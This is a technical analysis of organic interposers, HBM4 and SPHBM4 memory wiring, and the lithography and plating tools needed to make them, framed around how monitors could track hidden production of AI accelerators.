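Of the contractors quoted in Marvell's announcement, the president of SPIL's US subsidiary comes closest to claiming the work, saying that integration with redistribution layers gives Marvell flexibility in choosing a process for each part. Amkor's Kevin Engel repeats most of a sentence from the S-SWIFT sales sheet almost word for word, but applies it to "2.5D packaging technology" in general. His statement was probably stock marketing text. Marvell's description of its interposer as "industry-first" is also marketing and can only refer to the modular design, because TSMC had been producing organic interposers in volume since 2023.

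Marvell has kept working with these interposers. Ahmad and colleagues describe a 2026 test vehicle for optical links. Its organic interposer is about two reticles in size and has four layers at 2/2 µm line/space. The vehicle contains embedded silicon parts, however, and no memory.

Samsung is another possible supplier. It makes both HBM and fan-out packages, so it would not have to buy memory from another company. But the next-generation HBM design it presented in 2026 used an eight-layer silicon interposer. There is less evidence that Samsung can put HBM on an organic interposer than there is for ASE.

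### Yield, memory and customers

ASE, SPIL and JCET all list modules of about two reticles or more, and each Trainium interposer appears to need only a little over one, so interposer size does not clearly distinguish the contractors from TSMC. TSMC's 3.3 reticles would matter only for a package with many memory stacks on a single interposer.

Yields are harder to compare because the slides from Amkor and JCET don't include them, and SPIL's figure seems to leave out wiring that failed inspection. The contractors package switches and CPUs on RDL interposers, which suggests that their yields are acceptable for those products, but HBM is more demanding.

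In *Validation Of High Density Fanout Interposer Through Test Vehicles*, Yang, Chen and colleagues built interposers with lines 3 to 7 millimetres long to represent HBM connections, and reached 1/1 µm in their latest build. None of the lines broke in stress tests, but they risked short-circuiting in heat and humidity at 1.8 volts or more. HBM3 signal wires should be safer because they run at 0.4 volts. Metal also came away from the polymer where copper covered large unbroken areas, so designers may have to break up a solid ground layer, which makes it a less effective shield.

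The barrier to getting HBM is more commercial than technical. Amkor has assembled HBM2, HBM2E and HBM3 on silicon interposers for years, so its staff know how to handle the stacks. Memory makers sell their limited supply mainly to companies that design accelerators, and contractors receive the stacks when those companies send them for assembly. Anyone who already has a stockpile of HBM does not face this barrier.

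TSMC's clearest advantage is its customers. It makes most advanced processor dies and can offer to package them too, so an accelerator designer has little reason to move to a contractor unless TSMC is short of capacity. That may be changing. On its July 2026 earnings call, Amkor announced a ten-year packaging agreement with TSMC and a multi-year one with Nvidia. Zonebourse puts Nvidia's expected prepayments in 2027 at about $3 billion, twice the figure mentioned on the call. These agreements cover advanced packaging in general, and neither company has said they include organic interposers for HBM.

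A government running a hidden project would place the order itself and provide the memory and money, so yield would be the only one of TSMC's advantages that still mattered much. A contractor that already ships 2 µm wiring would start well ahead of a newcomer.

### Know-how under licence

Contractors can also acquire know-how that later export controls cannot take back. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, Jamestown Foundation, 2026) describes how the US chip designer AMD sold an 85 percent stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of the Chinese contractor Tongfu in 2016. The sale included a permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology. The plants may use the technology for any customer, and the licence would remain valid even if AMD sold its remaining share.

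The licence covers basic packaging processes, not organic interposers specifically. Wilcox argues that a company must master these processes before moving on to AI packages. He also reports that Tongfu named Huawei's chip-design subsidiary HiSilicon as an important customer, but he found no public record that Tongfu had used AMD's technology for anyone other than AMD. The case is therefore weak evidence that Tongfu can make an HBM interposer. It is better evidence that a list of capable companies will become outdated, because a licence can transfer know-how without any shipment of tools that a monitor could see.

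### How many companies could do it today

The table lists the companies with the best evidence of 2 µm organic wiring in production. For ASE and SPIL, the city shown is where the engineers who published the work are based, so the production lines could be elsewhere.

| Company | Location | Finest line/space and most layers | Largest interposer | Organic wiring | Evidence with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
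| TSMC | Taiwan, several plants | 2/2 µm, 6 layers | 3.3 reticles | Volume production | Measured links; shipping accelerators, according to analysts |
| ASE | Taiwan (Kaohsiung) | 1.5/1.5 µm, 5 layers | 2.0 reticles | Qualified; production line | Test vehicle with two stacks, generation not given |
| SPIL | Taiwan (Taichung) | 2/2 µm, 6 layers | 2.3 reticles | Volume production for switches | Simulation of HBM2 and HBM3 |
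| Amkor | South Korea | 2/2 µm, 6 layers | Not given | Volume production for data-centre CPUs | Sales material |
| JCET | China | 2/2 µm, 5 layers | 2.3 reticles | Volume production, according to JCET | Announcement naming HBM as an option |

Only TSMC, in Taiwan, has strong evidence of organic interposers for HBM in production. ASE, also in Taiwan, has assembled such a package as a test vehicle. Five companies in three countries have either assembled such a package or make similar wiring for other products. SPIL and Amkor are probably close to being able to make HBM interposers, since both have demonstrated six layers at 2 µm. JCET's ability is less certain because its published tests are much simpler than an HBM package.

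The number of suppliers could grow quickly. Samsung has much of the necessary experience, and the Korean company nepes has made 2 µm lines in development. Dai Nippon Printing would add production in Japan, and Amkor's Arizona plant could add production in the United States in 2028. If a contractor makes Marvell's interposers, it is already a supplier alongside TSMC.

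## HBM4 and SPHBM4: two ways to connect a wider memory to organic material

The contractors' organic interposers have at most five or six layers, about as many as HBM3 needs, but HBM4 needs more. According to *Redefining XPU Memory For AI Data Centers Through Custom HBM4*, a blog post by the chip-design company Alphawave Semi, HBM4 doubles the interface to 2,048 data lines, while the edge facing the processor stays the same length as in HBM3E. The number of channels also doubles, from 16 to 32.

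Engineers can fit more wires into the same width by adding signal layers to the organic interposer. They can also change the memory so that it sends the same data over fewer, faster lines. SPHBM4, a standard JEDEC published in mid-2026, reduces the number of lines enough that the memory no longer needs an interposer.

### Twice the wires on the same edge

If each HBM4 channel needs about 120 signals, as an HBM3 channel does, a stack needs about 3,840, or 349 per millimetre along an 11 mm edge. The wire-counting formula gives 1,375 signals across that edge for one layer at a 4 µm pitch with half the wires as ground, so three signal layers would be enough if the wires were spread evenly.

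Signals are again more crowded in the strip under the memory than on average. Signal Integrity Journal lists deeper rows of microbumps among the difficulties of HBM4. In the HBM3 layout that Kudo and colleagues studied, 24 signals pass through each 63 µm gap between contacts. If HBM4 keeps the same spacing and adds rows at the back, 48 signals would pass through each gap.

The table gives the number of signal layers for each way of counting. Layers for ground and power come on top.

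| Way of counting | HBM3 at 2/2 µm | HBM4 at 2/2 µm | HBM4 at 1/1 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the edge, half the wires ground | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Under the stack, no ground wires | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Under the stack, a ground on both sides of every signal | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Designers may manage with fewer than seven layers if they route some channels differently from others. Ahmad and colleagues describe how Intel did this for HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, on a silicon bridge with four routing layers. Intel put the longest wires on a layer where about 28 percent of their length runs through the most crowded area, and shorter wires on a lower layer where the share is about 84 percent. However, HBM4's interface needs extra supply voltages, and the wiring for them leaves less space for signals.

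A contractor with a six-layer process could use four layers for signals and two for ground and power. At 2/2 µm, four signal layers can connect all 32 channels only if no ground wires separate the signal lines. In Kudo and colleagues' simulation, unshielded lines of that size exceeded HBM3's voltage limits at 6.4 Gb/s, so the memory would probably have to run more slowly. At 5 Gb/s, for example, the stack would deliver 1,280 gigabytes per second, which is 38 percent less than the 2,048 that HBM4 reaches at its standard 8 Gb/s but 56 percent more than HBM3.

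The contractor could instead shield every signal and connect about half the channels. The stack would then deliver about 1,024 gigabytes per second at full speed, but half its memory would be inaccessible. Slowing the memory down looks like the better choice, since it keeps the full capacity and probably sacrifices less bandwidth.

### HBM4 on more than eight layers

TSMC added layers to connect the wider memory. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*, quotes a TSMC director as saying that CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L both use "over eight layers" for HBM4's more than 2,000 connections. This is close to what the table suggests, since seven shielded signal layers plus at least one each for ground and power make at least nine.

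Ahmad and colleagues, however, describe eight layers as the likely near-term limit of CoWoS-R. If HBM4 needs more than eight, TSMC's organic interposer would have slightly too few. The two figures may reflect different ways of counting, such as whether the layer of contact pads is included. GUC's work also suggests that HBM4 can run on CoWoS-R.

In April 2025, GUC (2025) announced that it had sent the finished design of an HBM4 test chip to the factory. The chip uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process and a CoWoS-R package. GUC's checks, made before any hardware existed, indicated that it would run at 12 Gb/s under all operating conditions. A year later, GUC demonstrated HBM4 at 12 Gb/s using a 3-nanometre chip and a partner's memory. GUC identified the package only as "CoWoS", though it says the circuits support all three versions. The chip was probably the one designed for CoWoS-R. If so, an organic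 interposer has carried HBM4 at 50 percent above the standard rate.

GUC has also tested a link between processor dies on eight layers of CoWoS-R. According to Ahmad and colleagues, GUC ran the signals on six layers at 2/2 µm, with ground wires between them, and reserved a seventh layer for power. At 32 Gb/s, the measured eye was open for 77 percent of the bit time, or about 24 picoseconds. At 36 Gb/s, which GUC has only simulated, the figure was 74 percent. The test shows that eight-layer organic wiring can carry signals four times as fast as standard HBM4's, but the link is 64 bits wide, so the test is little evidence of whether thousands of wires can be routed this way.

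Silicon designs for HBM4E don't have a clear lead in speed. The table shows published results from 2025 and 2026, with bandwidths calculated from the pin rates.

| Design | Wiring | Data lines × pin rate | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, HBM4E | Silicon interposer, 8 layers | 2,048 × 12 Gb/s | 3.1 | Design study |
| Intel, HBM4E | Silicon bridge, 10 layers | 2,048 × 12 to 16 Gb/s | 3.1 to 4.1 | Simulation |
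| GUC, HBM4 (2025) | CoWoS-R | 2,048 × 12 Gb/s | 3.1 | Design checks |
| GUC, HBM4 (2026) | CoWoS, version not given | 2,048 × 12 Gb/s | 3.1 | Demonstration with memory |
| Marvell, custom memory | Organic interposer, 9 routing layers | 1,024 × 32 Gb/s | 4.1 | Design study |

In Intel's simulation, the eye was open for about 67 percent of the bit time at 12 Gb/s, and for about 72.5 percent when the receiver corrected for interference from earlier bits. The opening stayed above 60 percent up to 16 Gb/s. These margins are comfortable, but simulations leave out many of the problems that occur in hardware.

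Silicon interposers also need many layers. Samsung estimates that HBM4E could require twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E and five times as many as HBM2. Its design uses about a fifth fewer layers than estimated by repeating a pattern of two signal layers and one ground layer, with the wires offset so that they shield one another. Six of its eight layers carry signals, the same number as in GUC's organic link. Silicon allows denser wiring than organic material, but for memory this fast, designers give up much of that extra density to widen and shield the wires.

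Nobody appears to have announced an accelerator that uses HBM4 on an organic interposer without silicon bridges. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has reached yields above 98 percent on its 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages for HBM3E and HBM4. At that size, these packages are probably CoWoS-L, so the figure is not good evidence about CoWoS-R.

### What each extra layer costs

Each layer of an organic interposer sits on the uneven surface of the one below, and the unevenness grows with each added layer. Depth of focus is shallow when printing fine lines, so this unevenness makes upper layers harder to print than lower ones.

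Alignment errors also reduce the space for wiring, because the designer has to make the lands larger to allow for them. If the lands in Kudo and colleagues' layout grew from 10 to 14 µm, the gap between them would shrink to 59 µm and hold six shielded signals per layer instead of seven. HBM4's 48 signals would then need eight signal layers, and the additional layer would be harder to align.

Each layer also adds to the warping of the wafer. In *Novel Low-Warpage Hyper RDL (HRDL) Interposer*, Taiwan's NYCU 3D IC Lab measured a warpage of 2,796 µm, nearly 3 millimetres, for a structure made by the usual semi-additive process. The lab's own process reduced this by about 95 percent, to 128 µm.

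In the new process, the researchers join redistribution layers by bonding copper to copper and polymer to polymer at low temperature, and use a laser to release the carrier wafers. They keep the cost down by not polishing the polymer. The resistance of their samples changed by less than 1.5 percent, both over 1,000 cycles between −55 and 125 °C and after 168 hours at 130 °C in humid air. But they show a structure with only three layers and don't report a yield. Bonding also requires equipment that an ordinary redistribution line doesn't have.

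Materials companies are trying other approaches to the same problems. Ahmad and colleagues report that Sumitomo Bakelite and the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a polymer that shrinks by only 4 percent when it cures at 200 °C, with lines at 2/2 µm. Resonac used the trench-and-polish damascene method to make 2/2 µm wiring on a 320 mm square glass panel, and imec and Fujifilm used it to reach 1/1 µm on wafers. Finer lines would reduce the number of layers but require extra polishing machines.

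Polymer can be an advantage against warpage in the finished package, which is a different problem from warpage during manufacture. Ahmad and colleagues say TSMC chose CoWoS-R for its liquid-cooling test partly because CoWoS-R tolerates warping better. Lightmatter, an optical-chip company, made a silicon interposer of about 2,100 square millimetres that bent by 59 µm when heated for soldering to a substrate. The company had to hold the substrate flat with magnets, and then reported an electrical assembly yield above 95 percent.

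The effect on yield is moderate if every layer has the 98.3 percent yield used earlier. About 90 percent of six-layer interposers would then have fault-free wiring, compared with 86 percent of nine-layer ones. Upper layers probably have lower yields. If the last three layers each yielded 96.6 percent, the nine-layer figure would fall to 81 percent. With chip-last assembly, these faults waste copper, polymer and machine time, but no memory.

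Going from six layers to nine increases machine time more than waste. Each layer needs one exposure for the vias and one for the lines, so nine layers need 18 exposures instead of 12. After allowing for the lower yield, a factory would need about 58 percent more exposures per good interposer, even if upper layers were as good as lower ones. An experienced company can manage that increase, but a newcomer that has trouble making six layers may be unable to put HBM4 on an organic interposer for some time, and older memory would be more practical.

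### Half the lines, then a quarter

Marvell's custom memory keeps the memory dies of HBM4E but replaces the base die at the bottom of the stack with one that has half as many data lines running twice as fast. The new base die also shortens the wires on the interposer from 6.5 to 1.5 mm. These changes let Marvell raise the bandwidth without adding to the nine routing layers or making the lines finer than 2/2 µm. GUC has measured a link running at 32 Gb/s, which makes the pin rate plausible, but Marvell has not shown working memory.

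SPHBM4, short for Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory, goes further. JEDEC announced in December 2025 that it had nearly finished the standard, and JEDEC has since published it as JESD330-4. It uses the same memory dies as HBM4 with another new base die, which has 512 data lines instead of 2,048. When the processor reads from memory, the data travel as follows:

1. The memory dies send data down to the base die over 2,048 internal lines, as in HBM4.
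2. The base die takes four bits that arrive side by side and sends them one after another on a single outgoing line. This is 4:1 serialisation.
3. The bits cross the package substrate at four times the rate of the internal lines.
4. A matching circuit in the processor spreads them out again.

An SPHBM4 stack keeps HBM4's 32 channels but gives each one 16 external data lines instead of 64. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* explains that the standard groups four channels into a "Quad Channel" with 64 data lines in total. The four channels share command and address lines, and extra bits on those lines let the receiver correct errors. Capacity is also unchanged. A stack contains 4 to 16 memory dies of 24 or 32 gigabits, so the largest holds 64 gigabytes.

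The standard covers pin rates from 22.4 to 46 Gb/s:

512 × 22.4 ÷ 8 = 1,434 GB/s

512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s

512 × 46 ÷ 8 = 2,944 GB/s

SPHBM4 matches the bandwidth of standard HBM4 at 32 Gb/s per line and delivers 44 percent more at 46 Gb/s. That is still less than the 3 to 3.3 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware gives for HBM4E. To fill the external lines at 46 Gb/s, the memory dies have to supply 11.5 Gb/s on each internal line, well above HBM4's standard 8. Tom's Hardware doesn't expect the first versions to reach the maximum speed.

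### Twenty millimetres of ordinary substrate

SPHBM4 has few enough lines to be wired on a package substrate. With wires 10 µm wide and 10 µm apart, one layer fits 275 signals across a width of 11 mm if half the wires are ground. SPHBM4's 512 data lines need two layers, while HBM4's 2,048 would need eight. Both need additional wiring for command, clock and error-correction signals.

The contacts can be further apart too. SPHBM4 allows bump pitches above 90 µm, compared with 30 to 60 µm for the microbumps on an interposer. A 90 µm pitch is still finer than the 150 to 200 µm usually used to connect an interposer to its substrate. In 2022, Patel listed only five companies working in very high volume at pitches below 100 µm, so a design close to 90 µm would still need a capable packaging plant. Many more companies could assemble one with a pitch of, say, 130 µm.

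SPHBM4 also allows wires up to 20 mm long, nearly three times the 7.1 mm that Kudo and colleagues assume for HBM3. Over that distance, capacitance is a greater difficulty than resistance. *CLIPGen* uses 0.036 ohms per millimetre for a substrate line 30 µm wide and 1.04 ohms per millimetre for a 3 µm line on silicon. By these figures, 20 mm of the substrate line has about a tenth of the resistance of 7.1 mm of the silicon line, and a 10 µm substrate line would have less than a third. But the 20 mm substrate line has about twice the capacitance, so the sending circuit has to supply more charge for every change in voltage.

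Echoes are a bigger problem, because part of each bit reflects from the end of the wire and disturbs the bits behind it. A signal in this kind of polymer travels at a little over half the speed of light and takes about 120 picoseconds to cover 20 mm. At 46 Gb/s a bit lasts 22 picoseconds, so five or six bits are on the wire at once. In HBM4, a bit at 8 Gb/s lasts longer than the signal takes to cross the interposer, so a much simpler circuit is enough.

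SPHBM4 therefore uses energy on circuits that HBM4 can do without. It needs equalisation and lane training, in which sender and receiver adjust the timing of each line before use. CLIPGen also adds resistors to absorb reflections once a link exceeds a certain length, and makes them stronger as the link gets longer.

Without details from a memory maker or a processor designer, Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to say whether HBM4 or SPHBM4 uses less power. It points out that fast lines tend to use more energy per bit than slow ones, and that the base die's conversion circuit probably uses a lot of power. But SPHBM4 has a quarter as many drivers and receivers. At 2,048 gigabytes per second, each extra picojoule per bit would add about 16 watts per stack, or 131 watts for eight stacks. That would matter to a company that runs hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but probably not to a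 government that wanted to hide a few thousand.

The conversion also adds a few nanoseconds of delay to each access. A read from DRAM already takes tens of nanoseconds, so programs that stream large blocks of data would slow down very little. Tom's Hardware is more concerned about inference (running trained models), which benefits from low latency.

Longer wires make room for more memory. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* calculates that a 25 mm processor edge has room for only two HBM4 stacks on silicon, because they have to sit right beside the processor. On a substrate, wires can run at an angle to stacks further away, so three SPHBM4 stacks fit. Even at the slowest pin rate, these would deliver 4.3 terabytes per second, slightly more than two standard HBM4 stacks. The article's author works for Eliyan, which develops links between chips on organic substrates, so this is the favourable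 case. Three stacks also use 50% more memory than two, which is a disadvantage for anyone with a fixed supply.

### Fewer interposers to watch, but a rarer base die

With SPHBM4, a monitor could no longer use the interposer as a checkpoint. A packaging company would solder the processor and memory directly to a substrate, so it would not need 2 µm lines or the machines that print them. Some accelerators would still need fine wiring between processor dies, and Electronic Design notes that designers could keep a smaller interposer or a silicon bridge under the processors. But Trainium's two processor dies already exchange data through the substrate, so an accelerator with that layout and SPHBM4 could do without an interposer.

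Tom's Hardware describes SPHBM4 as replacing the problems of silicon interposers with that of designing an extremely sophisticated base die. It doubts that foundries will struggle with this, but says memory makers have not yet shown that they can design a power-efficient one. SK hynix and Micron work with TSMC on base dies for HBM4E, while Samsung's memory division uses Samsung's own foundry. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung makes its HBM4 base die in SF4, a process for advanced logic chips.

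This could make counting easier, because an SPHBM4 base die has no use outside a memory stack, whereas a lithography machine for packaging can make both phone chips and interposers. Every stack contains exactly one base die, so an accelerator with eight stacks needs eight. A monitor with access to the foundries' records could compare the number of base dies with the number of stacks and declared accelerators. No memory maker seems to have announced an SPHBM4 product yet, so such a count could start from the first die, which is no longer possible for HBM3.

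This kind of count does not affect the older stockpiles, but SPHBM4 does not help them. Each stockpiled stack already has a bonded base die with the wide interface of its generation. These stacks still need an interposer or something with equally fine wiring, and so do processors designed for ordinary HBM.

The supply of base dies will depend on the process they need. According to Shilov, TSMC planned to make ordinary HBM4 base dies in both 12-nanometre-class and 5-nanometre processes. The older process is cheaper, but the newer one needs only 39 percent of the area and 35 percent of the power for the same circuit. SPHBM4's lowest standard rate, 22.4 Gb/s, is less than half its highest, which may allow less advanced designs. If a slow version worked at 12 nanometres, more foundries could make it than if it needed 5 nanometres.

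This matters most in China. 陳 reports in *為AI晶片降本解套！SPHBM4新標準正式發布* that Chinese chipmakers, who are short of packaging capacity comparable to CoWoS, are closely interested. Tom's Hardware suggests that they could benefit from SPHBM4 even more than American companies. A narrower interface takes up less of the processor's edge and area, which helps chips made in older processes. Tom's Hardware also says that Chinese packaging contractors offer nothing like CoWoS. That seems too strong, because JCET says its 2 µm organic interposers are in volume production, although it has not shown one with HBM.

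For Chinese companies, the memory is a harder obstacle than the packaging. Tom's Hardware says only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can make HBM4 dies, and that China's CXMT can barely make HBM2E. It also expects Chinese designers to find a 46 Gb/s interface difficult.

A Chinese memory maker could, however, apply the same idea to older memory. If it put HBM3 dies on a base die with 2:1 serialisation, the stack would need 512 data lines at 12.8 Gb/s, a much easier rate than 46 Gb/s, to deliver HBM3's full 819 gigabytes per second. This approach would require newly made stacks and a matching processor, and there is no public sign that anyone is working on it. But a monitor who watched only for dies that follow the JEDEC standard could miss such a stack.

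### A cheaper niche

SPHBM4 may never become common enough to change much. Tom's Hardware calls it a niche technology that will barely compete with HBM4 directly, and expects HBM4 and its faster versions to remain the choice for flagship accelerators. The largest accelerator designers already have access to CoWoS and are willing to pay for a package that gives more bandwidth. They are also moving towards their own base dies. Nvidia has announced custom HBM for its Feynman generation, according to Ahmad and colleagues, who estimate that memory circuits take up about 16 percent of the current Rubin processor.

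The savings are also uncertain. An SPHBM4 stack contains the same large, expensive memory dies as HBM4, so it doesn't relieve the DRAM shortage, and its base die probably costs more. Tom's Hardware's *Industry preps new 'cheap' HBM4 memory spec with narrow interface* says SPHBM4 is unlikely to replace GDDR, the cheaper memory on ordinary graphics cards.

SPHBM4 is most attractive to a designer who can buy HBM4 dies but can't get enough CoWoS capacity. If that shortage eases, much of the demand for SPHBM4 could disappear. With only a few customers, the base dies would come from a handful of foundry orders, which a monitor could easily track.

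## The lithography and plating tools: who makes them and how many exist

A monitor could try to find a hidden line that makes interposers for stockpiled HBM3 by tracking two machines it needs, the lithography machine that prints the wiring pattern and the plating machine that fills it with copper. Tracking works best when few machines exist and few companies sell them. For example, the extreme-ultraviolet machines in the most advanced chip factories all come from the Dutch company ASML. The machines that make 2 µm wiring are older, cheaper and much more common.

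### Why a mercury lamp is enough

A lithography machine can print 2 µm lines using a mercury lamp's ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 365 nanometres, which engineers call the i-line. ASML introduced its first i-line machine in 1986, according to *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (Raaijmakers, 2024).

The narrowest line that a lens can print is:

line width = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA

NA is the lens's numerical aperture. The factor k1 depends on the photoresist, the mask and how the machine lights the mask. It can't go below 0.25 for equal lines and gaps, and the process gets harder as k1 approaches that limit.

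Canon's specification page for its main packaging machine, *FPA-5520iV / HR Option / LF Option / LF2 Option*, lists an NA of up to 0.18 and a resolution of 1.5 µm. At the machine's 0.365 µm wavelength, those figures imply an undemanding k1 of 0.74. At the same k1, a 2 µm line needs an NA of only 0.74 × 0.365 ÷ 2, or 0.135.

A low NA has the advantage of a large depth of focus, the vertical range over which the image stays sharp. That range is roughly:

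depth of focus = wavelength ÷ NA²

The table gives the results of both formulas for three machines and for a lens just good enough for 2 µm. The figures for the XT:260, a new packaging machine, come from ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260*.

| Lens | Highest NA | Resolution (µm) | Implied k1 | Depth of focus (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough for 2 µm | 0.135 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 20 |
| Canon FPA-5520iV | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 11.3 |
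| Canon FPA-5520iV, high-resolution option | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 6.3 |
| ASML XT:260 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 3.0 |

For 2 µm lines, nepes used resist about 5 µm thick. Canon's standard lens therefore leaves about 6 µm for surface bumps and wafer warping, while the high-resolution lens at its highest NA leaves little more than 1 µm. Both Canon and ASML make the NA adjustable, so an engineer who only needs 2 µm lines can lower it to regain some depth of focus. The formula also underestimates the depth of focus for lines well above a lens's resolution limit, because wide lines tolerate more blur.

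The most advanced lithography would work badly for this job because its depth of focus is too shallow. An immersion machine, which chip factories use for much finer patterns, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35. By the same formula, its depth of focus is about a tenth of a micrometre, a fiftieth of the resist's thickness.

Aligning one layer with the next is also easy by the standards of chip factories. Canon specifies an alignment error of at most 0.15 µm. Kudo and colleagues at Dai Nippon Printing put vias 5 µm wide on lands 10 µm wide, which leaves a margin of 2.5 µm on every side. Most of the error that uses up this margin comes from the material, as polymer shrinks and embedded dies shift.

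### Steppers, panel machines and direct writers

The usual lithography machine is a stepper, which exposes one rectangular field, moves the wafer and exposes the next. Canon entered the packaging market in 2011 with the FPA-5510iV, according to CDRinfo's *Canon to Launch its First Back-end Semiconductor Manufacturing Tool* (2011). Thomasnet gives the machine's field as 52 by 34 millimetres, twice that of a chip-factory machine. The FPA-5510iV can also add a second wavelength from its 4.5-kilowatt mercury lamp to expose the thick resist for solder bumps more quickly, so it can print both wires and bumps.

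Its successor, the FPA-5520iV, has stronger suction to flatten warped wafers and a wider alignment camera to find shifted dies. The lens halves the size of the mask's pattern, so a 2 µm line on the wafer is 4 µm wide on the mask, and masks with lines that wide are easy to make. The main body is 2.3 metres wide, 3.3 metres deep and 2.7 metres high.

ASML entered this market late with the XT:260, a scanner that moves the mask and wafer past the light together during each exposure. Techzine's *First ASML scanner for advanced packaging delivered* (2025) reports that ASML had delivered the first one by the time it announced its results for the third quarter of 2025. The XT:260 accepts wafers up to 1.7 millimetres thick, more than twice the usual thickness, so it suits stacks of bonded wafers and carriers.

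Other machines expose rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Canon's first, the FPA-8000iW, has a resolution of 1 µm and handles panels of up to 515 by 510 mm (Canon, 2020).

Direct writers project the pattern from a computer file instead of through a mask. They use a chip of tiny, individually controlled pixels and sweep the pattern across the surface. The software can adjust the pattern for each panel to match where the dies ended up. Nikon has designed a direct writer for panels that can produce lines and spaces of 1 µm, according to TechPowerUp's *Nikon Announces Development of a Digital Lithography System With 1.0 Micron Resolution*. In May 2026, Nikon (2026) said it had received its first order for the machine. Direct writers would also remove one trail a monitor could follow, since their users don't have to order masks from an outside supplier.

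Second-hand machines from chip factories are the hardest to track. Tom's Hardware reports that factories have widely used ASML's old PAS 5500 i-line steppers and Canon's FPA-5520iV for both CoWoS and fan-out packaging. Chip-factory i-line machines have far better resolution than an interposer needs. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L* describes one that prints 220-nanometre features, a ninth of 2 µm. Their drawback is a high NA. At an NA of 0.5, the depth of focus is only 1.5 µm, so a packaging company would have to narrow the lens aperture or use thinner resist. The machines also have smaller fields, so they have to stitch large interposers together.

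Mask aligners are cheaper and simpler, but they generally can't make the wires. They have no projection lens and hold a full-sized mask just above the wafer, so the light spreads in the gap. A textbook estimate of the narrowest line they can print is 1.5√(λ(g + d/2)), where λ is the wavelength, g is the gap, and d is the resist's thickness. With 365 nm light, a 20 µm gap, and 5 µm of resist, that gives 4.3 µm. Pressing the mask against the wafer improves the resolution but damages the mask and spreads defects, which is unacceptable when each interposer has thousands of wires.

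### Ten or so makers in seven countries

About ten companies supply lithography machines for packaging, according to Raaijmakers (2025) in *ASML’s XT260 i-line scanner set to become most advanced litho system*. He names Canon and the American companies Onto Innovation and Veeco as long-established suppliers. GII's market report summary, *半導體微影術曝光設備*, adds several more, including SMEE in Shanghai. The table groups the makers by country of headquarters.

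| Country | Makers | Main machines for packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Canon, Nikon, Ushio, SCREEN, ORC | Wafer and panel steppers, direct writers |
| United States | Onto Innovation, Veeco | Wafer and panel steppers |
| Netherlands | ASML | Scanner, refurbished steppers |
| Germany | SUSS | Mask aligners, projection scanners |
| Austria | EV Group | Mask aligners, direct writers |
| Singapore | Kulicke & Soffa (K&S) | Steppers |
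| China | SMEE | Steppers |

The only available market share figure comes from MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Advanced Packaging Lithography System Market Research Report 2026* (2026), which says five companies sell more than 75 percent of these machines. It lists K&S, Onto, Ushio and Canon among the leaders and gives K&S's best resolution as 1.2 µm. Summaries like this are written to sell reports and don't explain their methods, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the figure is right, a monitor would need the cooperation of Japan, the United States and Singapore to see most new sales.

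Tool purchases would be harder to monitor in China, because a Chinese project could buy from SMEE and a monitor would then depend on SMEE's records or on Chinese inspectors.

### Growing copper through resist

The plating machine clamps the wafer at its edge, where metal contacts touch the copper seed beneath the resist, and lowers it into a bath of copper sulphate and sulphuric acid. When the machine applies a voltage, copper ions pick up electrons from the seed and become solid copper in the channels the resist leaves open. Organic additives slow growth in some places and speed it up in others, which keeps the surface smooth.

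Faraday's law gives the rate, because every copper atom needs two electrons:

growth rate = current density × molar mass of copper ÷ (2 × Faraday constant × density of copper)

By Faraday's law, a current density of 10 milliamperes per square centimetre deposits copper at 0.01 × 63.5 ÷ (2 × 96,485 × 8.96) centimetres per second, or about 0.22 µm per minute. A line 2 µm thick therefore takes about nine minutes to plate.

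Plating to the same thickness everywhere is harder. The current enters at the edge and loses voltage crossing the thin seed, so the edge tends to grow faster than the centre. With a seed 0.2 µm thick and half the wafer open, the voltage drop from edge to centre is about 24 millivolts. The drop grows with the square of the distance, so it is more than four times as large on a 600-millimetre panel. Isolated lines also attract more current than crowded ones and grow thicker. Manufacturers counter both effects with shields and extra electrodes that redirect the current, and with paddles that stir the bath close to the surface.

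How even the copper has to be depends partly on resistance. If the thickness varies by 10 percent either way, the resistance of the 30-ohm line between memory and processor varies from about 27 to 33 ohms, which a receiver can probably tolerate.

Uneven plating also makes the surface less flat. A 10 percent thickness error on a 2 µm line is 0.2 µm. Because the copper is too thick at the edge in every layer, the errors can add up to as much as 1 µm across the first five layers of a six-layer interposer. This does little harm with Canon's standard lens, which has about 6 µm to spare. The high-resolution lens has little more than 1 µm to spare and would need more even plating. By this estimate, a 2 µm interposer needs copper within about 10 percent of the intended thickness, and a factory aiming for 1 µm lines would want 5 percent or better.

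### A bump plater with a different recipe

Besides wires, packaging companies plate the copper pillars, about 40 µm tall, that often support the solder bumps under a chip. At the plating rate used for wires, a pillar would take three hours, so manufacturers use perhaps ten times the current and stir the bath hard to bring fresh copper to the bottom of deep holes. A bump plater usually also has nickel baths and tin-silver baths for the solder. A 5 percent error in a pillar's height is 2 µm, ten times the error permitted for a wire.

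A machine built to plate pillars may plate 2 µm wires too unevenly until its owner changes the bath, the current and the shields. But machines for pillars and wires work in the same way, and one with enough chambers can do both jobs. The process that Davis and San Jose describe for Deca has separate plating steps for the wires, tall copper posts, the pads under the chips and the pillars under the package. Any company that makes organic interposers this way therefore needs pillar plating too, and bump makers already have much of what they need to plate the wires.

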